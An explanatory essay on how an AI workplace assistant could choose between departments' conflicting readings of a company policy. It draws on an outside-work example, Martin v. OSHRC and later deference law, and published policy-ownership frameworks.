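# Whose reading of a company policy an AI should follow when departments disagree

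## How several departments come to interpret the same policy

Most large organizations have written policies on matters such as expenses, gifts, personal data and second jobs. Employees used to ask a manager or a colleague about them. Many now ask an AI assistant, and some assistants can also act on the answer, for instance by booking leave or starting a job transfer. This becomes difficult when several departments claim the right to interpret the same policy and disagree, because the assistant can act on only one interpretation.

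Suppose a company's policy requires employees to get approval before "outside paid work that could conflict with the company's interests". A distributor offers one of the company's field engineers an honorarium, a fee customarily given to thank guest speakers, for teaching a weekend course to the distributor's staff. The engineer asks the company's AI assistant whether the course needs approval.

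Compliance is the policy owner, meaning the department that the company's rules name as responsible for the policy. It says the engineer needs approval because the course is paid work and could conflict with the company's interests. Legal agrees that the course is paid work but sees no conflict, so it concludes that the engineer doesn't need approval. Human resources (HR) thinks a conflict is possible but doesn't count an honorarium as paid work, so it too would let the engineer go ahead without approval. The sales unit takes no position on the wording but says its engineers already have standing approval.

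Three of the four departments would therefore spare the engineer the form, but their reasons conflict. Legal holds that this is "paid work" but could not conflict, while HR holds that it could conflict but is not "paid work". If each question is put to a separate vote, there is a majority for "paid work" (compliance and legal) and a majority for "could conflict" (compliance and HR), which together mean that the engineer must ask. A vote can't settle the matter until someone decides whether to count the departments' conclusions or their answers to each question.

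### Why each department has a claim

A reading is a claim about what a policy's words require. Interpretive authority is the right to give a reading that others in the organization must follow. Each department can make a respectable case for having this authority, usually based on its daily work.

Legal advises the company on what statutes and regulations require and defends it in court. Its lawyers interpret texts for a living, and they will have to defend the policy's wording if the company disciplines the engineer and the engineer sues. Compliance designs programs to prevent misconduct, assesses risks, trains staff and investigates possible breaches. It is a control function, meaning its job includes checking what business units do, and it would have to deal with the consequences if the course went badly. HR handles hiring, pay, performance and discipline, so it regularly applies the words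 "paid" and "work".

A careful reader could accept or reject HR's distinction between an honorarium and pay. Some real organizations draw a similar one. Western Washington University has a separate policy, *Receiving Honoraria*, and the vice president responsible for it delegates its daily running to the head of human resources. 3M's *Conflict of Interest Principle*, in a 2019 text, lists second jobs and personal honoraria separately, but it gives both as examples of conflicts of interest, so it supports HR's reading only in part. CU Boulder's *Compliance Corner* (2025) treats a speaking fee and payment for outside work together, under one set of rules against private gain.

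The sales unit's claim has a different basis. Its managers know the distributor, assign the engineer's work and routinely approve requests. Some organizations formally give line managers the power to approve requests. Under the University of Findlay's *Conflict of Interest and Outside Employment Statement*, employees go to HR for advice on conflicts of interest but need their supervisor's written approval for outside employment. 3M's *Gifts, Entertainment, Meals and Travel Principle* likewise leaves approval of unusually generous hospitality to the supervisor, who should first consult the business unit's lawyer, the compliance department or the specialists in government contracts. But a supervisor who can approve requests may not have the broader power to decide which requests the policy covers.

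Companies also encourage the overlap, often for good reasons. Google invites employees with questions about its code of conduct to contact their manager, their HR representative or its ethics office. Having several places to ask makes it easier for a nervous employee to speak up, but it also means the employee can get different answers. Many policies involve more departments than the outside-work policy does. Compliance Kristy's *The Tough Stuff*, a consultant's guide to organizing policies, lists six departments that would likely help respond to a data breach.

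CEP Magazine (2026), a publication for compliance professionals, describes how departments come to interpret a new regulation differently. Legal reads the statute, compliance designs the controls and HR carries out the changes that affect staff. Ideally they do this together, but sometimes they read different sections and reach different conclusions. The same article gives an imagined case in which the departments try to avoid a question. An employee reports a manager for approving inflated invoices from a spouse's firm. Compliance sees a contract and possible fraud, and sends the report to legal. Legal sees an employee breaking a policy, and sends it to HR, which sees a breach of the code of conduct and sends it back to compliance. All three descriptions are accurate, and which department a matter "belongs" to depends a good deal on which of its features one mentions first. The same is true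 when departments compete for a question. The article is a practitioner's comic sketch, so it is some evidence that the pattern is familiar, but not evidence of how common it is.

### Readings, facts, exemptions and amendments

The four answers in the outside-work example sound like four readings, but the sales unit's is something else, and even legal's could be.

"No conflict" might be an interpretation of the policy, in which "could conflict" covers only a serious prospect of harm. It might also be a finding of fact that this course threatens nothing, because the distributor carries no rival products and the engineer will teach only what is already in the public manual. A lawyer and a compliance officer could disagree about that finding while understanding the policy in the same way. The distinction matters in practice because the person best able to interpret the words may know very little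 about the distributor. In the outside-work example, the departments agree on the facts, but legal and compliance disagree about how remote a possibility "could" covers.

The sales unit is claiming that its engineers are exempt and need not ask, whatever the policy requires of other people. Strictly, a standing approval satisfies the rule in advance instead of setting it aside, but the effect for the engineer is the same. The unit's claim can be true even if compliance is right about every word of the policy, so studying the phrase "outside paid work" won't settle it. Testing the claim requires finding out whether anyone granted the approval, whether that person had the power to grant it, and whether it covers paid teaching for a distributor.

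An amendment changes the policy itself. If the company adds the words "including honoraria", HR's answer is wrong from that day on, but it was not necessarily wrong before.

US securities law clearly distinguishes an exemption from an amendment. In 2003, the SEC, the federal securities regulator, adopted rules requiring companies to disclose amendments to the code of ethics that covers their chief executive and senior financial officers, and any waiver they grant to one of those officers. The rules define a waiver as the company's approval of a "material departure" from a provision of the code. They also cover implicit waivers, which occur when an executive officer learns of such a departure and the company fails to act within a reasonable time.

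These rules do not cover field engineers, but the categories fit their situation well. Standing approvals often begin as tolerance. Engineers teach a few courses, their manager knows, nobody objects, and after some years the unit describes the habit as a permission. The SEC's definition is a useful test of such claims because it depends on what an executive officer knew. A local sales manager's silence would usually not be enough.

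### Choosing an interpreter and choosing a reading

Suppose a lawyer in the legal department has studied the policy and still sees no conflict, but tells the engineer to seek approval because compliance reads the policy as requiring it. This is deference, which means accepting another body's reasonable reading of a text even when you would have read it differently. A judge may likewise let a regulator's interpretation of a rule stand while thinking another interpretation is better.

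When the lawyer defers to another body's reading, they follow it without being persuaded that it is right. They can defer only if the reading is reasonable. If compliance announced that "outside paid work" included unpaid coaching of a children's football team, that reading would not qualify, because unpaid coaching is not paid work. The usual reasons for deferring to a reasonable reading are that the other body knows the subject better, or that everyone gains from having one answer, even a slightly worse one.

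Deferring to an interpreter requires that someone has already chosen one, and that is a different task from choosing the best reading. A rule such as "follow the policy owner" selects an interpreter. Someone can apply it without opening the policy, and its result may change if the company moves ownership from compliance to HR, even though the text stays the same. Under a rule such as "give words their ordinary meaning", the reading is chosen by examining the text, regardless of who proposed each reading.

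In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used an analogy from sport to explain how a ruling can be final and still be wrong. Players can manage without an official scorer. They apply the scoring rule themselves and mostly agree. When they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, they add a second rule about whose application of the scoring rule counts, but the scoring rule doesn't change. The scorer has a duty to apply it, though a wrong ruling still goes on the scoreboard. Hart called such rulings final but not infallible. He contrasted this with an imaginary game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer chooses, so a ruling can't be right or wrong.

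If the company makes compliance's readings final, the engineer must ask for approval, though legal may still argue, perhaps correctly, that compliance has misread the policy. An assistant could correctly answer "yes" when the engineer asks whether to seek approval and "probably not" when a lawyer asks whether the best reading of the wording covers the course. Hart also argued that if the scorer's rulings depart often enough from the plain core of the rule, and the players accept them, the game is no longer the same one. The equivalent in a company is a department that gradually changes a policy while claiming only to interpret it.

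The logic of the comparison applies to a company, but the circumstances differ. A game has one scorer, who is appointed beforehand and isn't playing. A company may have appointed nobody to interpret the policy, or may have given two departments overlapping mandates, and the sales unit has an obvious interest in keeping its distributor happy. But a company can correct a bad ruling more easily than a legal system can. Hart's remedy for a supreme court's error is new legislation, whereas an executive with the right authority can often rewrite a policy in an afternoon.

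### How the dispute reaches an AI assistant

An AI assistant knows about the departments' disagreement only from the text it receives. That text includes the configured instructions, which the company's developers place before every conversation. *EvidenT* (2026) prints the instructions from one pilot of a workplace assistant. They require the model to answer only from the documents supplied, to cite those documents, and to reply "Not sufficient information to answer" where the documents do not allow an accurate answer. They do not cover documents that contradict each other or rank one department's documents above another's. If such an assistant received a memo from legal and a conflicting guidance page from compliance, it would have two different answers to the engineer's question.

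The documents usually come from an automatic search of company records. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants that work with such records, describes company knowledge as scattered across chats, emails, figures, reports and slides, with versions that conflict between sources and change over time. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents in companies, adds that retrieved material may be unauthorized or carry no record of its origin. An old HR page on honoraria could easily turn up beside compliance's current guidance, with nothing on either to show which department had authority over the question. The framework rates a bad action based on stale material as a higher risk than a bad answer. The outside-work example shows why, since an engineer can question an answer, but if the assistant closes the approval request by itself, the mistake may go unnoticed.

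One response is to report the disagreement, and *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) scores assistants on whether they do. In one of its examples, a memo gives the date of an event as October 28 and a website notice moves it to October 29. An answer that gives only the memo's date scores zero, and one that points out the conflict scores one. Pointing out the conflict would be honest but incomplete for the engineer, who still has to know whether to file the form. The date example is also easier because a notice of rescheduling replaces the earlier memo, while a newer page from HR replaces compliance's guidance only if HR had the authority to replace it.

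Staff may also relay another department's reading to the assistant. A sales manager may write, for example, that legal cleared these courses last year, and the assistant may have no way to check that legal said so. The usual chat format adds to the problem. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* that standard templates typically put all human input into a single "user" role. Unless the company adds information about identity and rank, a message from the head of compliance looks the same to the model as one from the engineer's friend in sales. How well AI systems handle such conflicting instructions has to be tested by experiment, and a later section takes up that question.

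The choice of reading matters more when an assistant answers many employees. IBM's AskHR handles more than 2.1 million employee conversations a year, according to *Transforming HR support with agentic AI*, published by the company. A language model classifies each question and routes it to a part of the HR material, such as benefits or payroll. Jon Lester, an IBM vice president responsible for HR technology, told UNLEASH in *IBM* (2026) that there are now 27 of these domains, and that on the first attempt the system could take in only half of the company's 7,000 policies. According to IBM's *Embracing the future of HR by becoming an AI-first enterprise*, 6% of questions went on to a human HR specialist in 2024.

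IBM reports no dispute like the engineer's. But an assistant built along these lines would probably use HR material to answer a question about outside work, and HR's reading could prevail across the company because HR built the tool. If compliance's guidance was among the documents that failed to load, the answer would not reflect it. When human advisers disagree, employees compare the answers they get and eventually discover the disagreement. If an assistant gives thousands of employees the same answer, compliance might never learn that there was a question.

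When departments disagree about a policy, an assistant could decide whose reading to follow in five ways. The first is to follow the department that wrote the policy and enforces it. The second is to follow the department the company has named as policy owner, usually in a policy framework, the document that sets out who writes and interprets company policies. The third is to divide the question by subject, so that HR might decide what counts as paid work and another department what counts as a conflict. The fourth is to follow the strictest reading, or to let legal and compliance overrule the business unit. The fifth is to refer the dispute to a superior all the departments share. Some would say instead that none of the departments' readings should bind the assistant when they disagree.

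## Follow the department that wrote and enforces the policy

The first way to settle a dispute between departments is to follow the one that wrote the policy and enforces it. People who write a rule usually know what they were trying to prevent, and people who enforce it know what happens when employees read it too loosely. In a small company, one person may do both jobs and is then the obvious person to ask.

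The best-argued version of this answer comes from US workplace safety law. In *Martin v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1991), two government bodies read the same safety regulation differently, and the Supreme Court unanimously decided that courts should accept the reading of the body that wrote and enforced the regulation.

### Two readings of a respirator rule

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 divides workplace safety regulation between two bodies. The Secretary of Labor writes safety standards, sends inspectors to workplaces and issues citations, which are formal accusations that can carry a fine. An employer can contest a citation before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, whose three members the President appoints with the Senate's consent. An administrative law judge hears the case first, the commissioners may review the result, and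 either side can then go to a federal appeals court. This arrangement, in which one body writes and enforces rules and another decides contested cases, is called split enforcement. Most US regulators, including the SEC, hold all these powers in a single agency and assign them to different staff.

CF&I Steel ran a plant near Pueblo, Colorado, that made coke, a fuel derived from coal, for its blast furnaces. Coke ovens give off carcinogenic vapors, so employees near them wore respirators. To check the fit, the company had them wear the respirators in a room filled with a strong-smelling vapor called banana oil. Anyone who could smell it had a leaking mask. Twenty-eight employees smelled it, and CF&I sent them back to work in the same respirators. The Secretary's inspector cited the company and assessed a $10,000 penalty.

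Two coke-oven regulations were relevant to the case. The first required employers to "institute a respiratory protection program" in line with a general standard for all industries, which called for training in which workers have a respirator fitted, test its seal and then wear it in a test atmosphere. The second, in the next paragraph of the rules, explicitly required employers to make sure each respirator fits properly. The inspector cited only the first and, according to the Commission, later acknowledged that it might have been the wrong one.

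The Secretary thought the program requirement obliged employers to ensure a proper fit and to act when a test revealed a leak, while the Commission read it as a requirement to train people. The Commission reasoned that the banana-oil test appeared in a passage about instructing workers, and that the next paragraph would be redundant if the program requirement already covered fit. It threw out the citation in 1986.

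The Commission's argument is respectable, and similar arguments often come up about company policies. If a policy has one clause on training and another on approval, a careful reader hesitates to read an approval requirement into the training clause. The Supreme Court assumed that the regulation was ambiguous and asked who should resolve the ambiguity. It never held that the Commission had misread the text.

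Appeals courts had disagreed about that for years. The Supreme Court cited three on each side. In *Dole v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, an earlier stage of the CF&I case, Baldock (1989) wrote for the Tenth Circuit and counted three that followed the Secretary and five that followed the Commission. CF&I's lawyers denied that there was much of a split, arguing that courts looked at both readings and adopted the more reasonable one. If so, it would make no difference whose reading courts were supposed to follow. The Justice Department's *Reply Brief For The Petitioner*, filed for the Secretary in June 1990, cited cases in response in which deference had decided the outcome. The Eleventh Circuit, for example, had held that the Secretary's reasonable reading controls even if it seems less reasonable than the Commission's.

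### The Court's three reasons

The Act did not specify who had the authority to interpret the regulations, so the Supreme Court inferred the answer from the Act's structure and history.

The Court first reasoned that the Secretary, who writes the standards, is in a better position than the Commission to "reconstruct" their purpose. "Reconstruct" is the right word, because the CF&I case carried a 1979 docket number and several people had held the office of Secretary by the time the Court ruled. Any advantage the Secretary still had must have come largely from the Labor Department's files and long-serving staff.

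The Court also reasoned that the Secretary has broader experience than the Commission. The Secretary's inspectors deal with problems at every kind of workplace, while the Commission sees only contested citations. The Court cited research showing that employers contested a small percentage of citations between 1979 and 1985. Contested cases are probably also unusual, since they tend to involve large penalties, odd facts or employers who can afford lawyers. The Commission could therefore easily misjudge how a reading would work in ordinary cases.

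The last reason was accountability. The House of Representatives had passed a version of the Act in which an independent board wrote the standards, a commission judged cases and the Secretary only enforced. The Senate's version, which prevailed, had the Secretary both write and enforce the standards. A Senate committee explained that one official should be responsible for making the rules and for seeing that they worked in daily practice, so that Congress could hold that official accountable. If the Commission could choose between reasonable readings, two bodies would share responsibility for the policy, and each could blame the other if it failed.

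Authorship and experience are reasons to think the Secretary's reading is more likely to be good. These reasons would be weaker if the Commission had the drafters' notes and the inspectors' records. Accountability is a reason to follow the Secretary even if the Commission knows just as much.

The Commission could still reject a reading that was inconsistent with the regulation's words or otherwise unreasonable. It also found the facts and applied the regulation to them, and appeals courts had to accept its findings if substantial evidence supported them.

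### The case for the body that decides disputes

Baldock had reached the opposite conclusion from the same statute, reasoning that Congress gave the Commission the normal powers of an agency that decides cases, and that deciding cases "necessarily encompasses the power to 'declare' the law". The argument also has force outside safety law, because if a judge must accept one party's reading of a rule, that party has won much of the case before the hearing starts.

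The history also supported this view. An early version of the bill let the Secretary judge alleged violations as well as prosecute them. Businesses objected that such an official would be biased against employers, so Congress created an independent Commission. Giving the prosecutor the last word on what the rules mean could be seen as taking back part of that concession.

Baldock required the Commission to give the Secretary's readings substantial weight and let it depart from them only if they were clearly wrong or the regulation was genuinely ambiguous. The Justice Department replied that this conceded very little, because deference matters only when a regulation is ambiguous.

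Baldock also proposed that a Secretary who dislikes the Commission's reading could amend or clarify the regulation. That puts the burden of unclear drafting on the drafter, which seems fair. A department has less reason to choose its words carefully if its own reading of them always prevails.

CF&I also raised a more pointed worry about bias, arguing that a reading offered in a penalty case is merely a "litigating position" adopted to win. The facts of its own case made the suspicion plausible, because an agency whose inspector may have cited the wrong paragraph has an obvious motive to read that paragraph as covering fit.

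The Supreme Court called these concerns important but overstated. The Commission finds facts independently, so the prosecutor doesn't also control the evidence. The Commission, and then a court, can also reject an unreasonable reading, which protects against bias. Letting the Commission substitute its own reasonable reading might "slightly increase" that protection, but it would defeat Congress's aim of holding one official accountable.

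The Court said that a litigating position, meaning an argument that lawyers devise on appeal after the agency has finished its work, deserves no deference. It treated a reading in a citation differently because issuing citations is part of the Secretary's official job. Courts can also consult the Secretary's earlier guidelines and manuals to see whether the reading has been consistent. A company could similarly trust a guidance page that compliance published last year more than an email that compliance wrote after the disagreement began.

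The Court's reply is more convincing as an account of what Congress wanted than as a general answer to the fear of bias. A reasonableness test rules out absurd readings, but an enforcer can still pick the harshest of several defensible readings every time.

### The limits of the ruling

The Court stressed that its holding covered only the division of power between the Secretary and the Commission under this one Act, and that Congress remained free to divide the powers differently in other statutes. Courts should defer to the Secretary's reading only if it is reasonable. The Secretary may first announce a reading in a citation, but courts may then consider whether employers had adequate notice when they judge whether the reading is reasonable.

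The justices sent the case back to the Tenth Circuit to decide whether the Secretary's reading of the respirator rule met that test. *CF & I Steel Corporation*, a November 1991 order by the Commission (OSHRC), describes what happened next. The Tenth Circuit found the Secretary's reading reasonable because it served the Act's aim of limiting workers' exposure to the emissions, and held that CF&I had violated the regulation. It left the Commission to decide whether the violation was willful and how large the penalty should be. In 1989 the same court had found the Commission's reading reasonable and ruled for the company. The regulation was the same both times, but the result changed because the court now had to follow the Secretary's reasonable reading rather than the Commission's.

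Another federal court had already deferred to the Secretary under the Mine Act, which similarly splits the work between the Secretary and a separate mine safety commission. Ginsburg (1989) wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion in that case, Cannelton. John Bushnell, a coal miner, had moved to a less dusty job in 1980 under a program for miners with signs of black lung disease. Cannelton Industries later transferred him again during a round of job cuts and reduced his pay. The Secretary's regulation protected the pay of a miner in the program "whenever" the employer transferred him. The Secretary took this to mean any transfer, while the commission thought it meant only a transfer away from dust.

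Cannelton was an easier case than Martin in two respects. A Senate report on the Mine Act had stated that both the commission and the courts should give weight to the Secretary's interpretations, so the judges had less to infer. The regulation's purpose was also well documented. The Secretary's 1980 explanation of the regulation said that fears about pay and job security may have kept miners out of the program, and that miners whom an employer transferred for other reasons, such as job cuts, would keep their other protections. A neighboring section expressly applied only to dust-related transfers, so the Secretary evidently knew how to write such a limit. An author's special knowledge of a rule's purpose matters less once the author has written that purpose down, and here a reader could have reached the Secretary's conclusion from the documents without deferring to anyone.

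In *Harry C. Crooker & Sons v. Occupational Safety & Health Review Commission*, Selya (2008) explained for the First Circuit that the rule in Martin applies only when the two bodies disagree. An inspector saw a contractor's backhoe working six or seven feet from a live power line, where a regulation required ten feet of clearance. The contractor contested a $2,800 penalty, arguing that compliance was infeasible. The commissioners declined to review the case, so their judge's decision against the contractor became final. Since that decision did not conflict with the Secretary's interpretation, the court did not have to decide whose interpretation to follow. It asked whether the decision was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful and whether substantial evidence supported the findings of fact.

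Feasibility was one of those findings, and Crooker lost largely because it lacked evidence. It had never contacted the power company before starting work. In many workplace arguments about policies, the departments similarly agree on what the policy requires, but the employee says that complying was impossible. Deciding whose interpretation to follow would not help in such a case.

### Where the ruling stands in 2026

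Two later Supreme Court decisions changed the law of deference. *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) kept the kind at issue in *Martin*, deference to an agency's reading of its own regulations, but made it harder to obtain. Judges must first try to resolve the ambiguity with the ordinary tools of interpretation. If they can't, they defer only if the agency's reading is reasonable, represents its official and considered position, and draws on its expertise. They will usually not defer to a new reading that takes people by surprise.

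*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now find the best reading themselves.

*Loper Bright* left *Martin*'s holding in place because *Martin* concerned a regulation, but it removed much of what lower courts had built on that holding. A few months before that decision, *Implications of Overruling Chevron for OSHA Enforcement Actions* (Brugato, 2024) described how appeals courts had extended *Martin*'s reasoning from the Secretary's regulations to the Act itself. At least three had even deferred to readings of the statute that appeared in citations. Other courts had refused to defer to positions the Secretary took only in litigation before the Commission.

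Two appeals court decisions from 2026 show what happens without such deference. In July the Fifth Circuit considered a rule that required employers to record work-related mental illnesses. The rule came from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the agency through which the Secretary enforces the Act. As the law firm Pillsbury recounts, the court accepted that OSHA's reading of "illnesses" in the Act "may be plausible" but held that the best reading covered only physical illnesses. It struck down the citation, the penalty and the rule. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Fifth Circuit Vacates OSHA Rule Requiring Employers to Record Work-Related Mental Illnesses* (2026), the Secretary asked for a rehearing in September only to save the rule from being struck down in that proceeding, and did not contest the court's reading of the statute.

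The other decision is closer to Martin, because the Secretary and a commission had disagreed. In the D.C. Circuit's *Secretary of Labor v. KC Transport, Inc.* (2026), an inspector had found two trucks raised for repair, without blocks to stop them moving, at a trucking company's yard about a mile from a coal processing plant. The Secretary could penalize the company only if the Mine Act applied. The Secretary said the yard counted as a "mine" because the company used it in mining work. The mine commission said it didn't, because it was neither at an extraction site nor on a road belonging to one.

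In 2023, while *Chevron* was still law, the D.C. Circuit found the statute ambiguous but declined to accept the Secretary's reading because the Secretary had not dealt with several clues in the text. In April 2026 the court read the statute without deference and ruled for the Secretary, two to one. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, found it odd that the judges had earlier been unwilling to defer to a reading they now found unambiguous. The Secretary prevailed over the commission, as in *Martin*, but this time because the judges thought the reading was right. The trucking company's lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation say it is continuing its challenge.

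Courts have continued to defer to the Secretary's readings of regulations. In a D.C. Circuit case between the Secretary and a mine operator four years after *Kisor*, Childs (2023) accepted the Secretary's reasonable reading of an ambiguous mine safety regulation on how to count an operator's past violations. In June 2026, Henderson (2026), in *TCP Specialists, LLC v. Secretary of Labor*, still cited *Martin* for the Secretary's role in making and enforcing safety rules. Neither of these rulings, nor the two 2026 decisions about statutes, involved a clash between the Secretary and a commission over a regulation. Under current law, the Secretary should still win such a clash if the reading passes the stricter tests in *Kisor*.

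The Supreme Court had reassured employers that the Commission would check the Secretary's readings, but for several years the Commission has been unable to do so. It needs two of its three members to decide a case, and it had no members between April and November 2025, according to the National Law Review's *Jonathan Snare Confirmed to OSHRC* (2025) and the Commission's announcements. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Morgan Lewis Partner Sworn in as Safety Review Board Chair* (2025) reported in late November that the Commission still needed a second member and that at least 30 cases were waiting.

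It is unclear whether the commission can decide cases now. OSHRC (2025) announced on its news page that its new chairman, Jonathan Snare, had been sworn in, but by August 2026 it had not announced a second member. The notices that OSHRC (2026) posted in October and early November show cases going forward for review, judges' decisions becoming final and an order in a settled case, but no decision by the commissioners in a contested case. A single member can direct a case for review, which stops the judge's decision from becoming final, but the case then has to wait for a second member. Similarly, a company ethics committee that has not met for two years offers little protection against an unreasonable reading of a policy, even if the policy names it as the place to appeal.

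### When different departments write, enforce and audit

The Secretary wrote and enforced the regulation in Martin, so all of the Court's reasons favored the same official. Some company departments are in a similar position. An information security team, for example, may write the password rules, investigate breaches of them and answer to the chief executive when an account is hacked. For a policy like that, it makes good sense to follow the reading of the department that wrote and enforces it.

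If legal drafts a policy, HR enforces it and compliance audits how well it works, authorship is a reason to follow legal's reading. But a company lawyer has a weaker claim to know the policy's purpose than the Secretary does, because the Secretary also issues the regulations. A company policy usually takes effect when an executive or a board committee approves it, and they may have wanted something different from what the drafter intended. The drafter may also have adapted a template from another company, in which case the disputed phrase may have no purpose to reconstruct.

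HR's experience with disciplinary cases is a reason to follow its reading of the policy. But HR mainly sees the cases that somebody reports. It may never hear about employees who ask first and get permission, and they increasingly ask an AI assistant. The assistant's logs could become the most complete record of how employees understand a policy and where it confuses them. Any department with access to the logs could then match much of HR's experience.

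Accountability is the hardest to assign. If the board expects the head of compliance to explain why a policy failed, accountability favors compliance. But compliance also resembles the Commission because it audits someone else's work, and the Supreme Court refused to let the Commission choose between reasonable readings. If compliance both interpreted the policy and audited HR against that interpretation, nobody would check the interpretation.

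The company could rank the three reasons, but Martin offers no method for doing so, because the Court never had to choose between them. The Court's argument about accountability supported keeping together powers that Congress had already given to one official. In a company that has divided those powers between departments, the same argument is mostly a criticism of the division. The company could still ask legal why the clause is there and HR how it has treated similar cases, and count both answers as evidence without treating either as binding. To give one department the last word, it would need some other ground, such as a formal decision naming a policy owner.

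Even when one department both writes and enforces a policy, the case for deference is weaker because company policies are much easier to change than federal regulations. Amending a regulation is slow, so Baldock's remedy was a real burden on the Secretary. If compliance loses an argument about the word "paid", it can propose a clearer word, so the loss does it little harm.

Employees also have less protection than CF&I had. CF&I could contest its citation before an independent judge, then before the Commission and then in court. An employee who thinks a department has misread a policy can usually appeal only to other people in the same company, and may get a court to review the matter only after losing their job. The Supreme Court relied on outside review to answer the concern about bias, so a company that adopts the Court's reasoning should provide some equivalent.

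### The engineer's weekend course

Compliance owns the outside-work policy and investigates breaches. If it also wrote the policy, the AI assistant should follow its reading and tell the engineer to seek approval. That reading is reasonable, because the engineer would be paid to teach and a conflict between a company and its distributor is not far-fetched. Legal may have the better view of how remote a possibility "could" covers, just as the Commission may have had the better view of the respirator rule, but the assistant would still follow compliance. It can also tell the engineer that legal disagrees.

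If legal wrote the policy, HR enforces it and compliance audits it, this rule doesn't tell the assistant which department to follow. If the assistant follows legal as the author, the engineer doesn't need to ask. If it follows HR as the enforcer, the engineer still doesn't need to ask, but for a reason that legal rejects. If it follows the department that answers for the policy, that may well be compliance, and then the engineer must ask. A vote would not settle the matter either.

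It also matters when compliance states its reading. Because the engineer is asking before the course, the reading serves as a warning, and following it takes only one approval request. If compliance instead first stated its reading in a disciplinary letter after the course, the engineer would have had no notice of it, and compliance would have an accusation to defend. An assistant helping HR draft the response should point this out and check whether compliance has treated earlier courses the same way.

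The sales unit's claim of a standing approval raises a question of fact. Under split enforcement, the Secretary's reasonable reading prevails, but the Commission finds the facts. By the same logic, compliance's authority over the meaning of "outside paid work" would not let it decide whether somebody with the necessary power had approved paid teaching for distributors. The sales unit should not decide that either, since it wants the course to go ahead. The assistant can ask for the record of the approval and, if nobody can produce one, direct the engineer to the form.

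## Follow the department the company has named as policy owner

A company can decide in advance whose reading of a policy counts by naming one department as its owner, even if legal writes the policy, HR enforces it and compliance audits it. When departments disagree, the AI assistant follows the owner's reading.

This rule leaves the assistant very little to judge. It can find a policy's owner with one search, whereas working out who wrote the policy or who has enforced it most takes research, and people may dispute the answer. The form for adding a policy to ServiceNow, a workflow product for companies, has an "Owner" field for a person and an "Owning Group" field for a team, according to ServiceNow's *Create a policy*. An assistant with access to such records could see that compliance owns the outside-work policy.

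The company also names the policy owner before the dispute, when nobody knows which employee will ask or what the departments will answer, so it is hard to choose an owner to get a particular result. Once the four departments have answered the engineer, choosing an interpreter amounts to choosing an answer. An assistant that chose the interpreter itself at that stage would struggle to show that it hadn't picked the reading it liked.

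The best reason to follow the named owner is that the company chose it. A department has authority over other departments only because the board, or executives answering to the board, gave it some. Those executives have good reasons to prefer a department that wrote the policy or has experience enforcing it. If an assistant weighed those reasons again in each dispute, it would be taking over their decision.

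Naming a policy owner can settle which department's reading to follow, even if the choice of owner was nearly arbitrary. Compliance Kristy, a consultant, writes that it doesn't really matter which of the six departments involved in a data breach owns the policy on responding to one, as long as one of them does. But if the company could just as well have picked another department, ownership is poor evidence that the owner understands the policy best. The owner's reading should then prevail only if the company meant the owner to decide what the policy means, and companies may not mean that. The same consultant advises employees to take questions about ambiguous wording to the person who approved the policy, who may not be its owner.

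### What owners do under published frameworks

Few companies publish their policy frameworks, but many universities and colleges do. In the *Policy Framework* of the University of Newcastle, Australia, the owner is an executive responsible for putting the policy into practice and keeping it current. In the *Policy Framework* (2024) of the University of Warwick, England, the owner is usually a head of department, who may delegate the drafting. *Policy Development and Maintenance*, a 2026 draft procedure from the British Columbia Institute of Technology, makes an executive the owner and has that executive appoint a "policy sponsor" to lead the work. *Key policy management roles*, from Federation University, Australia, gives owners the broadest duties of the four, including answering questions about a document's contents.

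| Institution | Owner | Who maintains the text | Who approves it | Who answers questions | Who interprets it | Who settles disputes over meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Newcastle | An executive | The owner, with a reviewer the owner nominates | An official or committee with delegated authority | A separate contact person | No one named | No one named, but a higher-ranking document prevails over a lower one |
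| University of Warwick | Usually a head of department | A policy author | Usually the executive board for new policies and an oversight group for revisions | No one named | No one named, but codes of practice and procedures interpret policies | No one named, but documents have an order of precedence |
| BCIT | An executive sponsor | The policy sponsor and a central policy office | The board, the Education Council or both | The policy sponsor | The responsible business owner, in advisory guidance | No one named |
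| Federation University | The document owner | The document owner | A separate approval authority | The document owner | No one named | No one named |

In all four, ownership mainly means maintaining the policy and putting it into practice. Newcastle's omission of interpretation is the most significant, because its framework deals with several other kinds of disagreement. The senior compliance manager settles disagreements about how risky a policy is, and the general counsel settles those about what type of review it needs, but nobody has the job of settling what a policy means.

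Owners also have little power to change a policy's wording. A Warwick owner can authorize minor typographical changes but must go to a committee for anything more. At Newcastle, even a rewording that makes a policy easier to read without changing its meaning needs an authorized official's approval. These limits suggest that an owner acting alone can't bind the whole university to one reading of a policy either. That inference isn't conclusive, because judges give binding readings of statutes they have no power to amend.

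BCIT's draft deals with the question more directly. It classes interpretation as "guidance", which the responsible business owner approves and which is "advisory, not mandatory". But the policy owner can also approve procedures, which set out required steps, after the leadership team has reviewed them. An owner who wanted a binding reading could put it in a procedure. This would be slower than sending an email, but the leadership team would see the reading before it took effect.

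Commercial software and advice for companies follow a similar pattern. Employment Hero, which sells HR software, lets administrators delegate a policy's maintenance to a named "responsible owner". Ethisphere, which advises companies on ethics programs, suggests that a committee of senior leaders, control functions and business units could oversee how the company manages its policies. Such a committee would be well suited to hear disputes about what a policy means, but only if the company gave it that job.

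Companies can explicitly grant the authority to interpret a policy, as some do in their insider trading policies, which restrict when employees may trade the company's shares. In the policy quoted in the *Form 10-K* (annual report) of Veritone, an AI software company, the head of the legal department serves as compliance officer, and that officer's interpretations are "final and not subject to further review".

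This is real authority to interpret, but only for one policy. Finality also suits the subject, since an employee who wants to sell shares needs a quick answer and a mistaken refusal usually only delays the sale. When the compliance officer is away, the chief financial officer or another employee the compliance officer chooses takes over "administration" of the policy, but Veritone does not specify whether the stand-in's interpretations are also final.

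### Running a plan and interpreting it

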